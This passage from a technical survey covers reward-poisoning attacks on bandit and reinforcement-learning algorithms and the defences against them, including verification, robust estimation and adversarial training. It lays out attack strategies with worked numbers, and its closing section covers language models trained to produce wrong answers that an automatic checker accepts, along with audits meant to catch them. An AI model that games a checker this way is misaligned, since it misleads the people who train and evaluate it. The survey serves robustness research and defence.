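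In the two-arm example, UCB would have a regret of about 276 if the means really were 0.7 and 0.8, and the attack changes the rewards by a total of twice that. The argument does not depend on how the learner estimates rewards or chooses arms. Building on work by Zuo and by He and colleagues, Wang and colleagues state the general result that if a learner has regret R without an attack, an attack that changes the rewards by a total of order R can make its regret linear.

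The better a learner performs without an attack, the less it costs to mislead it:

| Regret without an attack | Cost of an attack that makes regret linear | Cost for T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| log T | log T | 14 |
| √T | √T | 1,000 |
| T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |

At the extreme, a learner that ignores its rewards and picks arms at random is immune to manipulation. Its regret in the two-arm example is 50,000, which is very poor without an attack but half of UCB's regret under one.

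A learner that explores quickly soon stops pulling an arm that looks bad, so the attacker no longer has to falsify that arm's rewards. A more cautious learner, such as one with wider margins, keeps pulling the arm, so the attacker has to falsify its reward each time.

He et al. apply this argument to linear contextual bandits. Any algorithm whose regret without an attack is near-optimal, of order d√T, can have linear regret once the corruption budget reaches about √T. They point out that an algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4) without corruption could still have sublinear regret against such an attack.

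Wang and colleagues use the trade-off to derive a limit on regret guarantees when the budget C is unknown. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1. An attack with C = T^α can make the regret linear, so C^β must then be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 1/α. The attack term must therefore be at least C² for α = 1/2, as in PE-WR, and at least C^(4/3) for α = 3/4. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the guarantee for α = 1/2 is no better than linear regret, while the guarantee for α = 3/4 could be as low as about 42,000, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm achieves T^α + C^(1/α) for α above 1/2.

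### More arms give a strong adversary more power

Wang and colleagues also prove that a strong adversary with budget C can force any algorithm to incur regret of order KC, where K is the number of arms.

Suppose that one of ten arms pays 1 per pull and the others pay nothing. The attacker has a budget of 50 and changes the paying arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it, which hides the arm for 50 pulls. In 250 rounds, the learner can pull at most four arms more than 50 times each. If the paying arm is one of the other six, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost at least 200 in reward. With 20 arms, the same argument over 500 rounds gives a loss of at least 450, because the learner has more arms to search before the attacker's budget runs out. Bogunovic and colleagues' lower bound for linear bandits works the same way, with the number of features in place of the number of arms.

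In the ten-arm example, a medium adversary would use up its budget in 50 rounds, even if the learner pulled the rewarding arm in only a few of them. BARBAT's regret bound therefore includes C′ without multiplying it by K.

The difference is larger for long attacks. To keep the better arm's observed mean at 0.7 in the two-arm example, a medium adversary facing a randomised learner would have to lower that arm's reward in all one million rounds. These reductions total 200,000, about 360 times the strong adversary's 550. Plain UCB's choices are predictable, so a medium adversary attacking it also needs only 550.

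BARBAT's full bound is of order log²T + C′ when the number of arms and the gaps are fixed, even if the learner doesn't know the budget. Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a similar bound against a strong adversary, even one with C raised to a higher power. A learner with such a guarantee would have very low regret without an attack, so an attacker with a budget only slightly larger than log T could make its regret linear, which would contradict the guarantee.

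### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that this attack also succeeds against algorithms such as EXP3, even though they are designed for rewards that an adversary chooses.

Ma and Zhou use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. Their attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner pulls any arm except the attacker's preferred one, whose losses it leaves unchanged. If those losses never exceed 1 − ρ, each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to the learner's regret on the reported losses. A learner with regret of order T^α over T rounds can therefore make only about T^α/ρ such pulls, so the attacker's total change to the losses is also of this order. For EXP3, α is 1/2, so with a million rounds and ρ = 0.2 the total change is about 5,000, leaving out constants.

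The attack is harder if the preferred arm sometimes has a loss of 1, because the attacker can't give the other arms a higher loss. In those rounds, the attacker has to lower the preferred arm's loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. A larger reduction makes the learner favour the preferred arm sooner but adds more to the total change in the losses each round. With the best balance, that total is of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for EXP3. Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that has to work without knowing the learner's algorithm can do better in general.

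The attack succeeds because EXP3's guarantee compares the learner with the best arm *according to the observed losses*. After the attack, the attacker's preferred arm is the best by that measure, and the learner correctly finds it. Ma and Zhou also tested a version of EXP3 designed to resist corruption, and the attack worked efficiently against it too.

Low regret may not even be evidence that there was no attack. If two products are equally popular, one seller could make a platform show only its own product without causing any regret. In Ma and Zhou's example with T rounds, one arm always has a loss of 1 and the other 1 − 1/√T. A learner that always picks the worse arm has a regret of only √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds, which is within EXP3's normal guarantee. A designer who wants to prevent an attacker from promoting an arm therefore has to check more than regret.

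### When other arms expose the lie

In an ordinary bandit, an attacker can make any arm look bad without affecting the others, but the arms of a linear bandit all share the same weights θ, so the learner can use one arm's rewards to check another's. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, find that this check sometimes makes it impossible for an attack to succeed with only a small total change to the rewards.

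Their example has three arms with feature vectors x₁ = (0, 1), x₂ = (1, 2) and x₃ = (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to pull x₁ almost always. If the attacker can change the rewards only a little in total, most rewards from x₁ must be left unaltered, and the learner will estimate the second weight as 1. If the attacker makes the learner estimate the first weight as a, the other two arms appear to be worth 2 + a and 2 − a. At least one of these is 2 or more for any a, so x₁, which appears to be worth 1, cannot look best.

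Without x₃, the attacker can easily succeed by using a = −2, which makes x₂ look worthless while x₁ keeps its true reward of 1. In general, an attacker can promote an arm with little manipulation exactly when some false set of weights of limited size leaves that arm's mean reward unchanged and makes every other arm look worse than it. Ordinary bandits always meet this condition because each arm has its own weight.

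Resistance to attack depends on which arm the attacker wants to promote. In the three-arm example, an attacker cannot promote x₁ with a small amount of reward manipulation, but it can promote x₃. The false weights (−1, 0) leave the reward of x₃ at 1 and make x₁ and x₂ appear to be worth 0 and −1. The learner then incurs a regret of 2 in almost every round. To rule out small manipulations that cause linear regret, a designer has to check every inferior arm.

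If the condition holds, robust regression may not be enough. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that an attacker with a sublinear budget can successfully attack both LinUCB, which is essentially the same as OFUL, and Bogunovic and colleagues' phase-based algorithm. The attack uses a larger budget than the phase-based algorithm can tolerate, so the result does not contradict Bogunovic and colleagues' guarantee.

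### A test for reinforcement learning problems

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to linear Markov decision processes, where the mean rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of a feature vector φ(s, a). The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, and can change every reward after seeing the state and action.

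The test searches for false reward weights that make the target policy look best by the largest possible margin ε\*. It considers only the states that the target policy visits, and imposes three conditions:

1. In each of these states, the Q-value of the target action must exceed that of every other action by at least ε\*.
2. The rewards of the target actions must stay the same.
3. The false reward weights must stay within a size limit.

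If ε\* is positive, an attacker can make any learner with sublinear regret follow the target policy in almost all episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows only sublinearly. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and each deviation adds to the learner's regret under the false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that if ε\* is zero or negative, the standard algorithm LSVI-UCB resists every such attack, even though it has no special defence against corruption. Computing ε\* is efficient for problems with a limited number of states and actions.

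With H = 1 the test reduces to the one for linear bandits, and the three-arm example has ε\* = −1. Longer episodes provide another source of resistance, because the target policy may itself need the rewards that the attacker would like to falsify. Suppose each episode has two steps and starts in state A or state B, with equal probability:

- In A, going left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state X, where the reward is 0.
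- In A, going right gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state Y, where the reward is 0.3.
- In B, the only action gives no reward and also leads to Y.

The attacker wants the learner to go left in A, and no false reward may be below 0. It can lower the reward for going right to 0. But the target policy visits Y in every episode that starts in B, so the second condition protects Y's reward. Going right still appears to be worth 0.3, while going left is worth 0.1, so ε\* is −0.2. To succeed, the attacker would have to lower Y's reward by more than 0.2 in half of all episodes, a total change of about 100,000 over a million episodes. If no episode started in B, the target policy would never visit Y. The attacker could then set Y's reward to 0 as well, and ε\* would be +0.1.

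An attacker who doesn't know the rewards and transitions has to estimate them first. Under further conditions on the data and the learner, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues bound the cost of such an attack by order T^(3/4), ignoring its dependence on the size of the problem. If their procedure finds no attack, the problem may still be unsafe.

Few practical problems are exactly linear, so the experiments used a neural network to learn features that make a task approximately linear. The results differ from run to run, and the same task can have a positive ε\* with one set of features and a negative ε\* with another. The researchers collected 100 examples with a positive ε\* and 100 with a negative ε\*, and attacked the learner for 20,000 episodes. The attacker wanted a simulated cheetah to run backward, a car to climb the wrong hill, a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees, and the agent in FrozenLake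 to miss its goal.

| Task | Attack succeeded when ε\* was positive | Attack failed when ε\* was zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

The test therefore predicts the outcome well, but up to 12% of the attacks on supposedly resistant versions succeeded. The FrozenLake result is less informative, because a badly trained agent also misses the goal without an attack.

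The test is least reliable when ε\* is close to zero. In randomly generated linear problems, moderate noise in the reward weights reduced its accuracy to 73% when ε\* was between −0.1 and 0.1, and stronger noise reduced it to 60%. Outside that range, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign of ε\*. Since the sign can also depend on which features the network happens to learn, a negative value is weak evidence that the task itself is safe, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge.

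### If the attacker cannot choose the rounds

The guarantees for random corruption still hold despite these attacks. Suppose 2,800 rewards in the two-arm example were still lowered by 0.2, but were chosen at random from the million rounds. Only about eight of the better arm's first 2,800 rewards would be lowered, and their mean would fall by less than 0.001 instead of 0.2. Errors from miscounting, faulty sensors and careless raters can be random in this way, as long as they do not affect one arm more than the others.

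The guarantees can hold even against an attacker who sees which arm the learner has pulled. Suppose the attacker controls 5% of a website's visitors, and all visitors arrive in random order. The attacker's visitors always report 0 for the better arm and 1 for the rival. The better arm still has the higher observed mean, 0.855 against 0.81. Ordinary UCB's regret would rise from 280 to only about 1,400, even though the attacker controls 50,000 rounds. That is 18 times as many as the targeted attack needs.

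The random order is essential here. If the attacker's visitors can come back whenever they like, they can leave each time they see the rival arm and keep returning until they see the better one. They may then supply most of the better arm's rewards while making up a small share of all visits.

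## Testing against adaptive attackers and adding other defences

A test with huge false rewards at random moments checks a robust estimator only against the attack it was designed to stop. The main experiments with crUCB and med-E-UCB were of this kind, and both algorithms did well in them, although an attacker who concentrates on the best arm can defeat either one. A sound test runs the algorithm under at least five conditions:

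| Condition | Example with ratings from 0 to 10 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | All ratings are genuine | The cost of the defence |
| Random outliers | 5% of all ratings become 1,000 | Programming errors, or too little trimming |
| Plausible false values | 5% of the best arm's ratings become 6, and 5% of the others become 10 | Bias that remains after trimming |
| Concentrated attack | The best arm's first 20 ratings become 6 | A learner that gives up on an arm too early |
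| Optimised attack | A program searches for the false ratings that cause the most regret | Weaknesses of this particular defence |

The concentrated attack needs a second version that lowers every rating of the best arm slightly, so that none of them stands out.

Some attackers cannot change genuine rewards but can add fake records, such as reviews. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies attackers who can add only valid values, and only at certain times. Adding a few records at intervals can be enough to keep a good arm looking bad. Fake records also make the arm's estimated mean look more precise than it is. If an arm has 20 genuine rewards that average 0.9 and an attacker adds 20 zeros, the mean drops to 0.45. UCB's margin also shrinks by 29%, because the learner counts 40 pulls instead of 20.

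### A set of attacks to copy

Bogunovic and colleagues tested linear bandit algorithms with several attacks. Their attacker knows the true weights θ, sees each action and its noise before changing the reward, and stops when its budget runs out.

- The attack by Garcelon and colleagues lowers the expected reward of every arm except a target arm to −1, the lowest possible value.
- The oracle attack lowers the other arms only to 0.01 below the target, which costs less per pull.
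- The θ-based attack resembles the first one, but picks a new target in each round to match a false set of weights. It suits problems in which the available actions change.
- The flip-θ attack reverses the sign of every expected reward.
- The top-N attack lowers the reward to −1 whenever the learner pulls one of the three or five best remaining arms, so that the learner eliminates them.

They also chose when to attack based on how the defence works. Their phase-based algorithm starts by assuming a large attack budget and eliminates almost nothing, so an early attack would have little effect. With 40,000 rounds and a true budget of 150, the algorithm assumes a budget of 156 in its ninth phase and 78 in its tenth. The attack therefore began in the tenth phase, after more than 2,500 rounds, when the assumed budget first fell below the true one. They attacked algorithms without this protection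 from the first round.

The robust and ordinary algorithms had similar average regret over ten runs, but in the two worst runs LinUCB and Thompson sampling had linear regret while the robust algorithm's regret levelled off. A test should therefore report the worst runs as well as the average, and include enough runs to find rare failures. If a defence fails in one run out of 20, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 59 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

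### What to record

The main result of a test is regret in true rewards, but this does not show how much the attacker had to change the rewards. In the earlier example with a million rounds, UCB and med-E-UCB end up with nearly the same regret, but to defeat med-E-UCB the attacker has to make about twice as much total change to the rewards. A test should record this total and the number of changed rewards, and repeat the attack with several budgets to find the one at which the defence fails.

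The share of pulls that go to the attacker's target arm matters too, because regret hardly rises when the target is almost as good as the best arm.

Finally, the test should measure regret when nobody attacks. Without an attack, Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm had considerably lower regret when it was run with a known attack budget of zero than when it allowed for an unknown budget.

### A transformer trained against learned attackers

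Bogunovic and colleagues chose their attacks by hand and do not claim that these are the strongest possible. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead trained an attacker against each algorithm. Their own defence is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It reads the history of its actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. Its weights stay fixed during use, so it learns about a new bandit only from that history. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. False rewards in the history can mislead the transformer just as they mislead UCB.

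The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from many random tasks whose optimal actions are known. AT-DPT, the adversarially trained version, continues this training on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn which false rewards most reduce the transformer's true reward, while the transformer learns to predict the optimal action from a history containing the false rewards.

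The bandits in the main test have five arms with random means between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 500 rounds. With probability ε, the attacker can change the reward after seeing it. A non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to each arm's rewards. It is penalised if the square root of the sum of the squares of these five amounts exceeds 3, so it could lower one arm by 3 or all five by 1.34 without penalty. For comparison, a random attacker draws the five amounts by chance. An adaptive attacker is itself a transformer that reads the history before choosing each false reward.

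The table gives the average regret over ten repetitions. The adaptive and non-adaptive attackers were trained against AT-DPT. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random, ε = 0.4 | Non-adaptive, ε = 0.1 | Non-adaptive, ε = 0.4 | Adaptive, ε = 0.1 | Adaptive, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained on non-adaptive attacks | 13.8 | 39.7 | 14.1 | 22.8 | 44.6 | 88.1 |
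| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attacks | 21.3 | 41.4 | 19.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| DPT | 12.1 | 37.3 | 22.2 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 106.3 | 102.8 | 90.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.5 | 34.5 | 26.1 | 104.5 | 101.5 | 90.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 101.3 | 103.9 | 94.3 |
| crUCB, tuned | 15.8 | 32.0 | 18.9 | 88.4 | 67.2 | 85.1 |

If the algorithms were tested only against random attacks, crUCB would look best and AT-DPT worst. The trained non-adaptive attackers reverse that order. At ε = 0.4, they also triple the regret of Thompson sampling compared with random attacks.

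Among the algorithms that don't use a transformer, crUCB did best under every attack. But at ε = 0.4, its regret was still about half that of random choice. It has to trim 80% of each arm's rewards to tolerate that much corruption. Robust Thompson sampling did hardly better than the ordinary version.

Both robust algorithms needed tuning to do even this well. With the settings for ε = 0.1 and no attack, the original crUCB had a regret of 79, compared with 9 for the modified version in the table. The original can trim away all of an arm's few rewards, treat its mean as 0 and then rarely pull it. The modified version keeps pulling an arm until some rewards remain after trimming. Reducing σ₀, the assumed spread of honest rewards, worked about as well, which fits Niss and Tewari's finding that this setting matters most. Robust Thompson sampling worked best with an assumed corruption budget of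 0.5, far below the actual total of about 120, so its result is little evidence about the algorithm its theory describes.

### How far the training carries over

AT-DPT performed well against non-adaptive attackers trained against other algorithms. At ε = 0.4, its regret was between 24 and 30 against all of them. Training with an attack limit of 1 also helped against stronger attackers. Regret was 28.5 when the attacker's limit was 3 and 34.9 when it was 5.

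The protection did not extend to every new attack. The version trained on non-adaptive attackers had almost four times as much regret against an adaptive one, and did no better than crUCB. When the limit rose from 1 in training to 5 in a random attack, AT-DPT's regret was 69.8, compared with 41.9 for crUCB. Training on adaptive attackers gave the most even results but raised regret when there was no attack from about 14 to 21. The results for adaptive attackers are less certain, with confidence intervals of up to about ±27.

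The trained attackers were not the strongest possible. At ε = 0.4, random changes caused AT-DPT a regret of 39.7, while the non-adaptive attacker trained against it caused 22.8 under the same limit. Chance also decides which rewards the attacker can change, so none of these tests covers an attacker who falsifies all of an arm's first rewards.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested three other environments at ε = 0.4:

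- In linear bandits with two features and ten actions, AT-DPT had a regret of 2.5 under attack. LinUCB and a tuned robust version of it both had about 37.
- In Darkroom2, an agent searches a 5 × 5 grid for two goals worth 1 and 2 per step. AT-DPT earned 242 per episode under attack and natural policy gradient (NPG) earned 237, a difference within the margin of error. NPG needed 100 practice episodes in each new grid, while AT-DPT needed none. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and ordinary DPT 307.
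- In Miniworld, an agent uses camera images to find the right one of four boxes. AT-DPT earned 105 under attack, compared with 81 for DPT and 84 for PPO, a common policy gradient method. At ε = 0.1, PPO did slightly better than AT-DPT.

AT-DPT's advantage comes partly from training on tasks similar to those it will face, which lets it filter out false rewards that no such task would produce. This training requires many tasks whose optimal actions are known. When 30% of the training actions were second-best, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. AT-DPT has no regret guarantee against new attacks.

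### Working backwards from a minimal attack

If an attacker shifts all rewards for an action, there are no outliers to remove, but the agent may still be able to infer something about the original rewards from the altered ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) base a defence on this in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows the true transition probabilities and receives a complete table of rewards, which may be falsified. The attacker can change the table by any amount but makes the smallest change that achieves its goal.

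Let ρ(π, R) be the score of policy π under the reward table R, which is its expected discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The attacker replaces the true table R with the closest table R̂ that satisfies

ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + m for every other deterministic policy π

where π† is the target policy and m is the margin by which it must win. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

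max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R), over all tables R that this attack would turn into R̂

Their small example has one state and seven actions, and the attacker uses a margin of 1 to promote an action worth 3. Only three rewards change:

| Action | True reward | Reward after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 7 |
| Second-best | 9 | 7 |
| Target | 3 | 8 |

An agent without a defence picks the target and gets 3. The defended agent detects that two actions tie for second place, which is the pattern a minimal attack would leave. Such an attack lowers the tied actions and raises the target by the same total, so the three true rewards must have the same sum as the observed ones, 22. Picking each action with probability 1/3 therefore gives 22/3, or about 7.3, on average, whatever the true rewards were. Always picking one of the tied actions would give 9 or 10 here but guarantees only 7.

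For problems with many states, Banihashem and colleagues find the policy by linear programming, which took about two seconds for 100 states on a laptop. They prove that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the falsified rewards, which the agent can calculate. In a chain of four states, the true score was −0.42 for the target policy, 0.03 for the defence's policy and 0.34 for the best possible policy.

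### What the guarantee assumes

The agent has to know how the attacker measures the size of a change to the rewards. If the attacker minimises only the largest single change, some problems allow no guarantee.

It also needs an upper limit on the margin m. If the limit is too low, the agent accepts the target policy and has no protection. Suppose the limit is 2 and the four unchanged rewards in the example are at most 6. An attacker who uses a margin of 3 instead of 1 gets past the defence, while the size of its change rises only from 6.2 to 7.8. If the limit is too high, the agent may mix in inferior actions when nobody has attacked. With genuine rewards of 10 and 9, it would pick both actions equally often and lose 0.5 on average.

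The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes rewards slightly more than necessary. If the attacker lowers the second-best action's reward to 6.9 instead of 7, the tie disappears. The agent then mixes only the best action and the target, and gets 6.5 instead of the 7.5 it calculated. This is still more than twice what it would get without a defence.

The agent could use a robust estimator to build the reward table when some individual rewards are also false at random. Estimation errors would break exact ties, so the agent would have to treat nearly equal values as tied. Doing so helped in experiments where the researchers added noise after the attack, but it can lower the score when there is no noise. No theorem covers the combination.

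### Learning the attacker's margin

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) considers an attacker that repeatedly changes its margin in response to the defence. The target policy stays the same, so the agent is uncertain only about the margin. In each round, the agent receives a new falsified reward table, assumes a margin, computes the defensive policy and then learns that policy's true score.

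The Exp3-DARP algorithm treats the possible margins as the arms of a bandit and chooses among them with EXP3. With D margins and T rounds, its regret against the best fixed margin is at most of order √(TD log D). For 20 margins and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, ignoring constants, out of a maximum of 10,000. A second algorithm has lower regret when the true rewards follow a fixed distribution, but it must be given the true reward table and the attacker's strategy after every round.

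In a navigation task with nine states, always assuming a margin of 0.5 led to linear regret, as did having no defence. Running EXP3 directly on all 512 policies was much slower than choosing among 20 margins. Nika and colleagues also prove that defences that do not use the falsified table, or that operate without knowledge of the attack model, can have linear regret.

The same approach could in principle choose how much a robust estimator should trim. In either case the agent needs a true score after every round, and an attacker who can falsify that score can also influence which setting the agent chooses.

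### Verifying a limited number of rewards

Trusted rewards allow a learner to recover even if an attacker can falsify everything else. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, let the learner pay to see the true reward of any pull, through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, has two steps:

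1. Verify every pull until the best arm is known with probability at least 1 − 1/T.
2. Pull that arm for the rest of the run and ignore all further rewards.

False rewards in the second step have no effect because the learner does not use them. The expected number of verified rewards is of order log T/Δ² summed over the inferior arms, and the regret is of order log T/Δ, as without an attack. In the two-arm example with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2,760 verified pulls per arm if the gap is known. Together, the two arms' verified pulls take up about 0.6% of the run, and the regret is about 280 instead of nearly 100,000. Rangi and colleagues prove that order log T verified rewards are also necessary. Another version, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration with exploitation and has guarantees of the same order.

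A fixed number of verifications, B, is less effective because it may be too small to separate arms with similar mean rewards. Against an unlimited attacker, the worst-case regret over T rounds with K arms is at least of order T√(K/B). With two arms and 5,000 verified rewards, the learner may be unable to separate arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.02, which would lead to a regret of about 20,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. Separating them would take 25 times as many verified rewards as separating arms that differ by 0.1.

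Secure-BARBAR combines a fixed number of verified rewards with unverified ones and keeps each arm's estimate within a band around its verified mean. With 1,000 verified rewards per arm and a 5% failure probability, the band extends 0.043 to each side, plus a sixteenth of the estimated gap. The attack then adds regret of at most order K · min(C, T/√(B/K)), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms, C the size of the attack, T the number of rounds and B the total number of verified rewards. Over a million rounds, the second term is about 31,600, so verification improves the bound only for attacks larger than that. The guarantee covers a medium adversary. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method against a strong adversary with a known budget, but leave open the case of an unknown budget and the extension to reinforcement learning.

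Verification also addresses the main weakness of robust estimators, which is that they cannot detect a shift in all of an arm's rewards. In the two-arm example, the attacker lowers the better arm's observed mean from 0.9 to 0.7. If rewards are 0 or 1, the mean of 50 verified rewards from that arm has a standard error of 0.042, so the 0.2 difference would be clear. The designer could use a robust estimator for scattered errors and spot checks of each arm for systematic ones, provided the attacker cannot falsify the checks.

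### Audits in language model training

Automatic checkers for language models have the same problem when a model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that feedback from the checker alone cannot reduce these answers without also reducing correct ones. Auditing whether accepted answers are correct can avoid this trade-off if the resulting correction is strong enough.

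*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies which answers to audit and what reward to give a wrong answer that an audit catches. It proposes starting with the groups that have the fewest accepted answers, because GRPO gives each accepted answer in those groups the largest advantage. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, the one falsely accepted answer had an advantage of +2.65. Correcting its reward from 1 to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Changing the reward to −1 instead gives the answer an advantage of −2.65, so the model learns to avoid it.
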